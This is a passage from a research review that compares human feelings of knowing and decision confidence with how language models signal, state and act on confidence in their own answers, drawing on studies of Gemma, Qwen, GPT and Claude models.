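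Simple statistics of a model's activity, taken before it began to answer, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. But the four models, from smallest to largest, correctly described only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes in all five attempts. This strict marking penalized some answers merely for being cut off, and more lenient marking raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. In a typical error, a model correctly identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski but credited him with a world championship he never won.

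The models also almost never used the signal. Of their 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented people, two were refusals and one was hedged.

A familiarity signal can look excellent or useless on the accuracy test, depending on the questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous people and gets 70 right, then answers 100 questions about people who don't exist and gets them all wrong. Its confidence is equally high for every famous name and low for every invented one. Each right answer gets higher confidence than 100 of the 130 wrong answers and ties with the other 30. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (100 + 15)/130, or 0.88, but it falls to 0.5 on the famous people alone because all those answers tie.

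Models have other signals that are more closely related to the answer. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that is active in text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. In an older Gemma model, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. For the famous athletes in Brzezinka's study, agreement among five sampled answers scored as high as 0.87, while the familiarity statistics did no better than the model's uncertainty about its first token.

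False recognition persists in newer models. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize a specific person behind 14–20% of invented names. Some newer models do seem to limit what they write about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what models could state about 600 entities with varying amounts of information on Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the expected facts about the best-documented entities and 24% about the least documented, but its statements were about equally accurate for both groups (79% and 76% correct). DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy fell from 63% to 51%.

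### Which wrong answers models give

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, studied what happens when a model answers without knowing the fact. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5, all now old. They asked the models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players, and measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

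They had no access to the models' training data, so they estimated popularity from Wikipedia. For a single entity, they counted its pages in different languages. For a pair of entities from a question and an answer, such as a film and a director, they counted the articles that mentioned both. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the use of such estimates. For OLMo, a model whose training text is public, an entity's frequency in that text correlated strongly with its popularity on Wikipedia.

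Roughly 40 to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, depending on the dataset. The range for the other five models was 44 to 79%. Ni and colleagues think the models tend to fall back on popular names, but a model that picked wrong answers at random from equally popular candidates would pick a more popular one about half the time. For films, GPT-3.5's typical wrong director was much less popular than the right one, with 5 Wikipedia pages compared with 21.

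The evidence is much stronger for basketball, where 69 to 79% of the other models' wrong answers were more popular than the right one. GPT-3.5's typical wrong birthplace had 186 pages, compared with 75 for the right one. It also repeated the same cities, naming only 13 different ones per 100 wrong answers, compared with about 80 different answers per 100 for films and songs.

Ni and colleagues then examined whether popularity also predicted confidence in these wrong answers. They used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after adjusting for others. The table gives the range across models. The basketball range covers only three models because the Qwen2.5 models got so few birthplaces right.

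| Partial correlation with confidence in wrong answers | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning both the question's subject and the answer | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Popularity of the answer | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Popularity of the question's subject | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer if it was often mentioned together with the film or song on Wikipedia. For example, a model might confidently name a film's producer when asked for its director. The answer's popularity alone predicted confidence less consistently.

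This pattern disappears for basketball, where the player's fame predicted confidence best. Ni and colleagues point out that few articles mention both a player and a birthplace, so the number of such articles varies too little to predict confidence well, and that nearly all the wrong answers were popular cities. Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. Models gave popular wrong answers most often in this dataset, yet it is also where an answer's popularity least predicted their confidence in it. The study is also correlational, so it can't show that popularity causes overconfidence.

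Tests of newer models mostly measure which answers they choose rather than how confident they are. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found a bias towards popular options in multiple-choice questions that did not shrink as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed the bias. It was weaker in models that reason before answering.

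Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested recent models from four developers with descriptions that fitted two scientists, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The models made many of these errors even though they gave the deciding fact correctly when asked about it separately. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to strong associations between a name and a particular fact. For example, a model may answer "Einstein" when the description is of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. This fits the finding for films and songs, where the link between question and answer mattered more than the answer's fame.

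### Correcting confidence with Wikipedia

Ni and colleagues also tried to correct the models' overconfidence. Using answers they had already marked, they trained a small network to make a better estimate from a model's confidence and the popularity measures. On new answers, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

Most of this improvement did not depend on popularity. A standard method that rescales token probability according to the model's past accuracy reduced confidence in wrong answers to 0.305 and ECE to 0.038. Popularity improved sensitivity, which rescaling can't do. Adding the number of articles that mention both question and answer raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

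The same data can be used for a version of the self-information test, in which an outsider uses only Wikipedia, not the model's confidence, to predict whether the model's answer is right.

| Basis of the prediction | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's token probability | 82% correct | 81% | 69% |
| Articles mentioning both the question's subject and the answer | 88% | 87% | 62% |
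| Both combined | 90% | 88% | 70% |

Predictions based on article counts did better than the model's own confidence for films and songs, but worse for basketball. Combining the two worked best in all three cases, so the model's confidence contained information that the article counts lacked. Nelson and his colleagues found something similar when they compared people's feelings of knowing with a table of question difficulty.

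However, this outsider has an unfair advantage. An article that mentions both a film and a director is often evidence that the director made the film, so counting such articles comes close to looking up the answer. A table of question difficulty, by contrast, doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Another model with similar knowledge would be a fairer outsider.

### Teaching a model new facts

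If a model's confidence reflects its own knowledge, it should change when that knowledge changes. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* by asking models, before they answered a question, whether they could answer it correctly. They measured the model's self-judgment as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

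Fu and colleagues first looked for where in the network this judgment arises. They corrupted the model's representation of the question's subject, which disrupted the judgment, then restored the original activity one layer at a time to see which layers repaired it. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, restoration worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. Earlier research had located the recall of facts about one third of the way through. The judgment may therefore be a later step that uses the results of recall, although they warn that the location depends on the prompt and the method of intervention.

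They then trained seven models on the answers to trivia questions and tested them on other questions.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | AUROC of self-judgment before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 |
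| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 |

All seven models answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at telling which questions they could answer. The two smallest were already close to chance at this, and several of the other declines are small, but the 3B model lost nearly all of this ability.

This fails the correction test, but not permanently. Training the judgment directly after the facts raised AUROC above its original value in all seven models. Over three rounds of new facts, the AUROC of a judgment trained only after the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and the share of incorrectly answered questions that received a "yes" rose from 46% to 75%. Retraining the judgment each round kept AUROC near 0.80. In two older Llama 2 models, self-judgment remained at chance even after training, although their answers improved.

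### Related words and invented towns

After training the judgment, Fu and colleagues also tested what influenced it. They placed short texts before 1,460 trivia questions, excluding any texts that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average self-judgment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 44% |
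| Related sentences, correct | 0.68 | 51% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.77 | 40% |

Some of these changes were reasonable, since related words and correct sentences also helped the model answer. But incorrect sentences raised its self-judgment the most while slightly lowering its accuracy, and unrelated words sharply lowered its self-judgment without making it less accurate. The model's self-judgment therefore fails the relevance test, much as people's feeling of knowing does when wrong fragments of an answer strengthen it.

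Self-judgment also tended to be higher when the model's errors were consistent. Among 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, average self-judgment was 0.41 when its wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when they agreed most. The overall correlation between agreement and self-judgment was modest, at 0.24.

Although Fu and colleagues took the name and several ideas from Koriat, they warn that their training "does not instantiate or validate" the process he described in people. They trained the judgment to predict correctness and did not repeat the cue tests on an untrained model, so the sensitivity to related words could have come from their training or existed before it.

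Unfamiliar names can also change a model's judgments about facts it seems to have learned. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were true, false or neither. They then repeated the questions after showing the models a list of 100 statements that were either from well-known fiction (such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific) or made up (such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates).

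After reading the inventions, the typical model stopped accepting just over half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. After reading well-known fiction, it stopped accepting 27% of them. The difference was similar for word meanings. Neither list has any bearing on whether Surat is in India, so changing the answer looks like another failure on relevance and correction.

But the models may not have lost a belief, since a hundred statements about nonexistent cities could lead even a careful reader to suspect that the next question was also about an imaginary world. When the researchers instead trained a classifier to identify true statements from the models' internal activity, and counted the fictional or invented statements as true, its classifications of the real facts hardly changed. It reclassified fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities, and fewer than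 8% of those about word meanings, as not true. Dies and colleagues also could not observe familiarity directly or fully separate it from related factors, such as how well the training data covered a topic.

### How far the human parallel goes

Haiku's mistake about Karpathy closely fits Reder's cue-familiarity account of people. A familiar name makes both the model and a person more likely to try to answer, even when they do not know the fact.

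The comparison is inexact because exposure and knowledge are harder to separate in the studies of models. Priming made questions more familiar to people without teaching them the answers, but Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model could recall facts about it. Their signal might therefore reflect how often a name appeared in the model's training data, as in Reder's account, or whether the model had stored facts about the entity, which would be closer to Hart's idea of a monitor that detects memories. Researchers could separate the two by training a model on text that mentions a name often but gives almost no information about the person.

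Caution also has different origins in models and people. Haiku refused by default because its developers trained it to decline, and it guessed when the prompt was not formatted as a conversation. In Reder's account, people's caution comes from never starting to search. The gate in Haiku seems mainly to control whether the model replies, but the attention changes in Gemma suggest that familiarity can also affect a model's recall.

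Similar errors are weak evidence of a similar mechanism. A mercury thermometer and a digital one both read too high in direct sunlight, though they work differently. Any system that relies on a usually valid cue will make mistakes when that cue is misleading, whatever its mechanism. Evidence about mechanism has to come from interventions, which are easier in models because researchers can suppress one feature and ask exactly the same question again.

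## Checking one's own answer: perceptual decisions in people, stated confidence in models

The familiarity signals in Haiku and Gemma help determine whether a model answers at all, but they don't check the answer afterwards. People can check their own answers in some tasks. For example, a typist who hits the wrong key often reaches for the delete key before she looks at the screen or anyone tells her about the mistake. If a model could do something similar, that would be evidence against the claim by Quattrociocchi and his co-authors that models have no internal monitor for probable error.

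### Confidence that can disagree with the answer

*First-order confidence* is read from the signal that produced the answer. *Second-order confidence* comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, which can reach a different conclusion. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares the two mathematically for simple choices, such as whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right.

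Suppose each display gives a person noisy evidence, *X*, which averages +1 when the dots drift right and −1 when they drift left, with a standard deviation of 1. She answers "right" whenever *X* is above zero and is correct 84% of the time. If her confidence is first-order, it comes from the same *X*. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in "right" should be 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ), which is 73% when *X* is 0.5 and approaches 50% as *X* approaches zero. It can never fall below 50%, because evidence that favoured "left" would have made her answer "left", so she can feel unsure but can't conclude that she has made a mistake.

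That changes if the evaluation draws on other evidence. In Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model, she takes in more of the display after committing to an answer. In their second-order model, the choice and the evaluation use separate but related streams of evidence. They illustrate this with two people who watch the same dots. One makes the choice, and the other, who sees that choice but not the evidence behind it, rates how likely it is to be right.

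| How confidence arises | Evidence behind the answer "right" | Evidence behind the rating | Confidence in "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Postdecisional | 0.5 | 0.5, then a further −1.0 | 27% |
| Second-order | Unknown to the rater | −1.0, and the fact that the answer was "right" | 42% |

In the last row, the rater's own evidence gives only a 12% chance that the dots are drifting right. But the other person is correct 84% of the time, so her choice of "right" is also evidence, and it raises the chance to 42% if she and the rater make independent errors. Fleming and Daw propose that people evaluate their own choices in the same way. If the evidence behind the choice and the evidence behind the confidence rating were identical, the second-order model would reduce to the first-order one.

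The 50% floor applies only to choices between two options. Suppose a system answers an open question with "Sydney", giving it a probability of 30%, "Canberra" 25%, and other cities the rest. Its first-order confidence already implies that "Sydney" is probably wrong, but still cannot rank another answer higher. Low confidence in an answer to an open question is therefore not enough to show a second-order evaluation, which has to contain something that the first-order signal lacks.

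### People judging what they have just seen

In laboratory tasks that demand quick responses, people rapidly notice their own errors without feedback. Fleming and Daw point to the error-related negativity, a change in the brain's electrical activity around the time of the response. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, argue that error detection and confidence judgments may follow common principles. On that view, people detect an error when their confidence in a response is at its lowest.

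Other evidence suggests that confidence behaves like a computed probability of being correct. In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues trained rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. They recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while the rats waited to find out if they had earned a reward. As the mixtures became easier to tell apart, the neurons' activity indicated more confidence after correct choices and less after errors. When the rats could give up waiting and start a new trial, their behaviour followed the same pattern. In 2016, Joshua Sanders and colleagues found the same pattern in people's confidence ratings when they judged which of two streams of clicks was faster and which of two countries had more people.

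People are less confident in their mistakes on easy trials than in their mistakes on hard ones. When the dots drift strongly to the right, only an unusual amount of noise can make the evidence favour "left", and it will usually do so only slightly, so confidence is low. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, note that in the standard model, average confidence is 75% for a display that favours neither answer, although accuracy on such displays can only be 50%. The person cannot tell that the display is neutral, because noise makes it look like evidence for one side. She can be overconfident on these trials and still be perfectly calibrated overall.

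However, these patterns are weaker evidence than they appear. Fleming and Daw show that all three of their models produce the divergence between correct choices and errors, so observing it does not show that a person is making a second-order evaluation. Rausch and Zehetleitner show that an ideal observer need not produce it either. If she can also tell how clear each display is, her confidence should rise with clarity even when she is wrong.

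*Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (2018) concludes that the experiment by Sanders and colleagues could not determine whether confidence is Bayesian. In its own experiments, which varied the reliability of what people saw, people took their uncertainty into account, but simple rules of thumb described their ratings better than Bayes' rule did. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, found mostly Bayes-optimal ratings when people chose first and rated their confidence afterwards. When people did both at once, they were about as likely to use a rule of thumb as to rate optimally. Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, add that researchers rarely test the competing explanations against one another.

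Both first-order and second-order processes have some direct support. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded neurons in monkeys judging the motion of dots. Shortly before the monkeys responded, neurons involved in making the choice carried information about whether it was correct, as a first-order account requires.

Other experiments favour the view that people evaluate a decision separately from making it. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* (2021), people watched a sequence of tilted patterns and judged which of two sets they came from. They tended to settle on an answer before the sequence ended but kept monitoring the later patterns to judge their confidence. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports two experiments in which people's confidence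 reflected their accuracy more efficiently when they knew which response they had made. Fleming and Daw's model predicts this, because in the model people use their own choice as part of the evidence for evaluating it.

### Too much weight on the chosen answer

An ideal observer weighs the evidence for her choice against the evidence for the alternative. People seem to give too little weight to the evidence for the alternative. Suppose one display contains some rightward motion and a little leftward motion, and another contains more of both, adjusted so that people are right equally often. People should be equally confident about the two displays, but they tend to be more confident about the second.

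Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021) explain this with a simulated neural network in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*. Units that strongly inhibit their rivals respond to the difference in evidence between the two sides and determine the choice, while units with less inhibition respond to the total evidence for one side and determine confidence. The error resembles the one Koriat found in the feeling of knowing, where people counted how much came to mind without checking how consistent it was. Other researchers have argued that giving extra weight to the chosen side is reasonable for a visual system adapted to natural scenes, so it may look like a mistake only because of the laboratory displays.

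Paz, Insabato and colleagues (2016), in *Confidence through consensus*, propose that many loosely connected parts of the brain each sample the evidence, and that confidence depends on how closely those parts agree. They too reject the idea that confidence is a simple balance of evidence for and against. Their proposal is close to Koriat's self-consistency model and to sampling agreement in language models.

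The second departure from the ideal is *metacognitive noise*, random variation that affects the confidence rating but not the choice. It might arise, for example, when one part of the brain receives a signal from another imperfectly. In the drifting-dots example, a first-order observer with no such noise would have an AUROC of 0.80. If noise as large as the noise in *X* were added between her choice and her rating, her AUROC would fall to about 0.67, while her accuracy would stay at 84%. Blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, shows an extreme separation of performance from confidence. People with blindsight can tell some stimuli apart far better than chance but have a poor sense of whether they succeeded.

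### Where Gemma's stated confidence comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for a second-order evaluation in Gemma 3 27B. They disclose that they all work for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. They had the model answer trivia questions, then showed it each question again with the answer it had given and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model answered 77.4% of 7,858 questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

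The researchers compared two hypotheses about when the model computes this confidence. The *just-in-time* hypothesis is that it does so only when it reaches the request for a rating. The *cached retrieval* hypothesis is that it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result and retrieves it when asked. The two can be distinguished because a model's state at any token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In the prompt, the answer was followed by a line break, the instructions about confidence and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. Any confidence signal at the line break must therefore have formed before the model processed the request.

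They began by steering the model. They took 25 correctly answered questions on which the model had been most confident and 25 on which it had been least confident, and calculated the average difference in its activity between the two sets. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, steering worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token immediately after the line break.

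They then used *patching*, the damage-and-restore method from the study by Fu and colleagues. They replaced the model's representation of each answer with an average over other answers so that the model could no longer assess the answer, and stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activity at the line break in one layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none.

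The line break might have stored the content of the answer instead of an evaluation of it. To test this, the researchers transplanted the line break's activity from one question to another. When a high-confidence question received activity from a low-confidence one, the model's confidence rating fell, and the reverse transplant raised it. Transplants between questions with similar confidence had smaller effects.

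Finally, they blocked particular tokens from drawing on others. When the final colon could not draw on the question or the answer, the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. This is strong evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis. Blocking the colon from drawing on the line break made no difference with the original prompt, perhaps because the signal had already spread through more than a hundred tokens of instructions. With a much shorter prompt, the same block changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20%, in earlier layers. The signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

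Token probability explains little of this signal. Six measures of token probability together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activity at the line break accounted for a further 38%. Interventions just before the answer, where the model's state determines its first token, did not affect stated confidence. Although stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of the answer, it was slightly worse than average token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

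The main results held with a confidence scale from 0 to 100, on mathematical problems, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, whose stated confidence had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65. The swaps gave less clear results on multiple-choice exam questions, where Gemma rated nearly all its answers highly. Patching and swapping also worked in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Erasing the signal at the line break had no effect in that model, probably because the written reasoning carried the same information.

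Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether rewording the prompt or telling the model to sound confident changes the stored signal. They also told the model at the start of the prompt that it would see an answer it had given earlier. The signal forms before any request for confidence, but these experiments don't show that it is equally strong when a user simply asks a question.

### Catching and correcting errors

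A second-order signal should let a model reject some of its own answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing Gemma 3 27B its answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asking whether each was correct. The model approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it missed most of its errors. But its rejections were informative. Since 75.5% of its answers were right, these figures imply that about five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong.

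Token probability did not explain which errors the model caught. Among the wrong answers, it predicted the model's verdict no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence predicted it with an AUROC of 0.74. Activity at the line break, before the model had processed the request to check, predicted the verdict with an AUROC of at least 0.89. This last figure is high partly because it measures how well one part of the model predicts another. It shows that the verdict was largely determined before the request, but it does not measure whether the verdict was right.

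The researchers then asked for the answer again. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. About a third of the changed answers were right, and overall accuracy rose to 79.2%. Because the model always produced its most likely token, the improvement could not have come from random resampling. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the evaluation gave the model a different ranking of the possible answers.

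Another possible explanation is that the second answers were longer. The first prompt required a short answer without reasoning, while the second answers often included reasoning, which can itself help a model recall a fact. The marking also adds some uncertainty, because GPT-4o marked both sets of answers, and its marks agreed with simple text matching for 93% of the first answers but only 84% of the second.

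Activity at the line break also contained a little information about which corrections would succeed. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, this activity predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while the model's stated confidence and other outward signs were almost no help in predicting this. A similar analysis of Qwen 2.5 7B gave an AUROC of 0.77. So the model's visible output leaves out some information that it could use to decide whether to try again.

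Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers invented by GPT-4o and attributed in the prompt to "the candidate" than at rejecting its own. Its d′ for telling right answers from wrong ones was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible inventions and 5.08 for absurd ones. This could be another case of a model favouring an answer because it is labelled "your answer". But Gemma's own errors are also the wrong answers it finds most convincing, so they would be hard for it to reject under any label.

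### Deciding when not to answer

A monitor is useful only if it affects what the system does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined more often when its confidence had been low the first time. Its confidence predicted whether it declined better than the question's difficulty or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text.

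The researchers also steered Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, it declined 28.2% of questions. Pushing its activity towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and pushing it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The result is less surprising given that they built the steering direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline. The direction therefore probably included a tendency to decline as well as uncertainty.

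In all four models, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. Yet stated confidence was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers consider this consistent with a second-order evaluation but say it does not establish one.

GPT-4o made poor use of the information in its token probabilities when deciding which questions to decline. On a separate set of questions, those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. But when it declined 56.6% of the questions, it got only 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Declining the same number of questions, but always those with the lowest confidence, would have raised its accuracy above 90%, assuming that confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. The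 prompt may partly explain the gap, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o also declined too often when the researchers told it to decline below a particular level of confidence. At 80% confidence, it declined half the time even when the threshold was only 46%.

### A stated number that ignores the signal

Before Cacioli trained it, the small Gemma model expressed almost none of its internal information about correctness. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied this gap in three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had the models answer each question 50 times to measure the success rate, then tried to predict that rate from a model's activity before it began to answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions correlated with the actual success rate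 at 0.80. Miao and Ungar could also predict the number the model would give when asked to rate its chances of success without solving the problem.

These two predictions relied on nearly unrelated directions in the model's activity. Their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A single pair of directions could mislead, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions, one set for each quantity. The two sets were about as far apart as random ones.

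The gap widened when a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. With a different method of calculating the directions, cosine similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell to −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning, but their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the interference would have to come from preparing to solve the problem. People in Aitchison and colleagues' study also did worse when they chose and rated at the same time, though the cause may be different.

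Miao and Ungar then corrected the stated confidence by using a small program to estimate the success rate for each question from the model's activity, and steering the model's stated confidence towards that estimate. On mathematical problems, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B. The models' activity therefore contained information about their success rate, but the result does not show that the models use it on their own, because an outside program extracted it and steering applied it.

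Miao and Ungar's conclusion is compatible with the findings on Gemma 3 27B, because the two groups measured different things. Miao and Ungar asked for a forecast before the model answered, as in experiments on the feeling of knowing, while Kumaran and colleagues asked for a rating of a finished answer. A model could be fairly good at evaluating a finished answer and still be poor at forecasting whether it will find one. Model size may also matter, since even the larger Gemma is well behind current models.

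### What kind of monitor this is

The experiments on Gemma refute the claim that models have no internal monitor, if a monitor is an internal signal that evaluates an answer and influences what the system reports. They also weaken the suggestion by Steyvers and Peters that a model may not form a second-order evaluation unless prompted to. But they do not show that the evaluation is as well grounded as a person's.

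This evidence doesn't show whether people's or models' confidence is more accurate, because AUROC depends on the task and the tasks were different. People judged motion, sounds or miscellaneous general knowledge, while the models mostly answered trivia questions. Within each task, confidence tracked correctness imperfectly for both. A person in the drifting dots example loses information between making her choice and rating her confidence, while the models lose it between their internal activity and the confidence number they state.

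Perceptual decisions are a strong case for the relevance of human confidence, because the evidence comes from the thing people are judging, although they neglect part of that evidence. Kumaran and colleagues describe Gemma's signal as an evaluation of how well an answer fits the question. This is relevant but risky, since a popular misconception may fit very well. None of these studies altered an irrelevant detail to see whether the stored signal changed.

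In the second-order model, Fleming and Daw treat evaluating oneself as the same computation as evaluating someone else, so a person has an advantage over an onlooker only if she has evidence that the onlooker lacks. Knowing which button she pressed improves her judgment, but anyone watching would know that too. Gemma can also evaluate answers it didn't produce, and none of these studies compared its judgments with those of another model that had similar knowledge. In the abstention study, activity just before the answer contained no further information about correctness that helped explain when the model declined to answer. Steyvers and Peters cite a 2024 study suggesting that models predict their own behaviour better than they predict another model's. That is evidence that a model has private information about what it will say, which is different from information about whether its answer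 will be true.

People and models differ most clearly in how they can correct an answer. Someone watching dots can keep looking after she has answered, and what she sees may contradict her. Gemma checks an answer against what it learned in training, without new evidence about the world, so if it learned a mistake, the check is likely to repeat it. This part of the argument by Quattrociocchi and his co-authors holds, but it applies equally to a person who checks a remembered date by trying to remember it again, and it doesn't apply to a model that looks the date up.

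## People and models answering the same questions

Researchers must give people and models the same questions to find out whose confidence is better, but most early studies of models included no people. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), by Miao Xiong and colleagues, found that models were mostly overconfident when asked to state their confidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such conflicting results partly to differences in how confidence is measured. It adds that training on human ratings made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated. These models are now long out of date.

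### Five tasks for people and chatbots

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, made the most detailed direct comparison. Between late 2023 and March 2025, they gave five tasks to people and to chatbots that were free to use at the time:

- 502 people predicted the winners of a week's American football games.
- 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars.
- 164 people had 15 seconds each to say what 20 rough sketches showed.
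- 110 people answered 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024.
- Another 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether the most expensive jacket in its bookstore cost more than $125.

Each chatbot did a task between 9 and 100 times. People and chatbots rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. Cash and colleagues measured calibration from the final estimates and sensitivity from the individual ratings. The AUROCs below are averages over individual people or over separate runs of a chatbot.

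| Task | Who answered | Share right | Own estimate afterwards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 61% | 59% | 0.62 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66% | 67% | 0.61 |
| | Bard | 57% | 66% | 0.62 |
| Oscars | People | 41% | 48% | 0.68 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 58% | 65% | 0.79 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 68% | 68% | 0.63 |
| Sketches | People | 62% | 64% | 0.83 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 63% | 80% | 0.77 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 72% | 0.83 |
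| Trivia | People | 52% | 44% | 0.55 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 63% | 78% | 0.60 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 75% | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73% | 68% | 0.66 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 62% | 0.57 |
| University | People | 52% | 56% | 0.57 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 54% | 76% | 0.55 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 67% | 0.57 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64% | 68% | 0.53 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47% | 58% | 0.53 |

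Neither people nor chatbots were consistently better at estimating their own scores. Cash and colleagues also calculated how far each person's or chatbot's estimate was from the actual score. On average, chatbots' estimates were closer than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as close in four and further off in seven.

Luck explains part of the chatbots' advantage. Someone who guesses on 22 two-option questions will get 11 right on average, but her score will typically differ from 11 by about 1.9. Even if she knows she is guessing, she can't predict that difference. A chatbot that gives nearly the same answers each time has a more predictable score. Sonnet's trivia scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 questions, compared with 2.2 for people.

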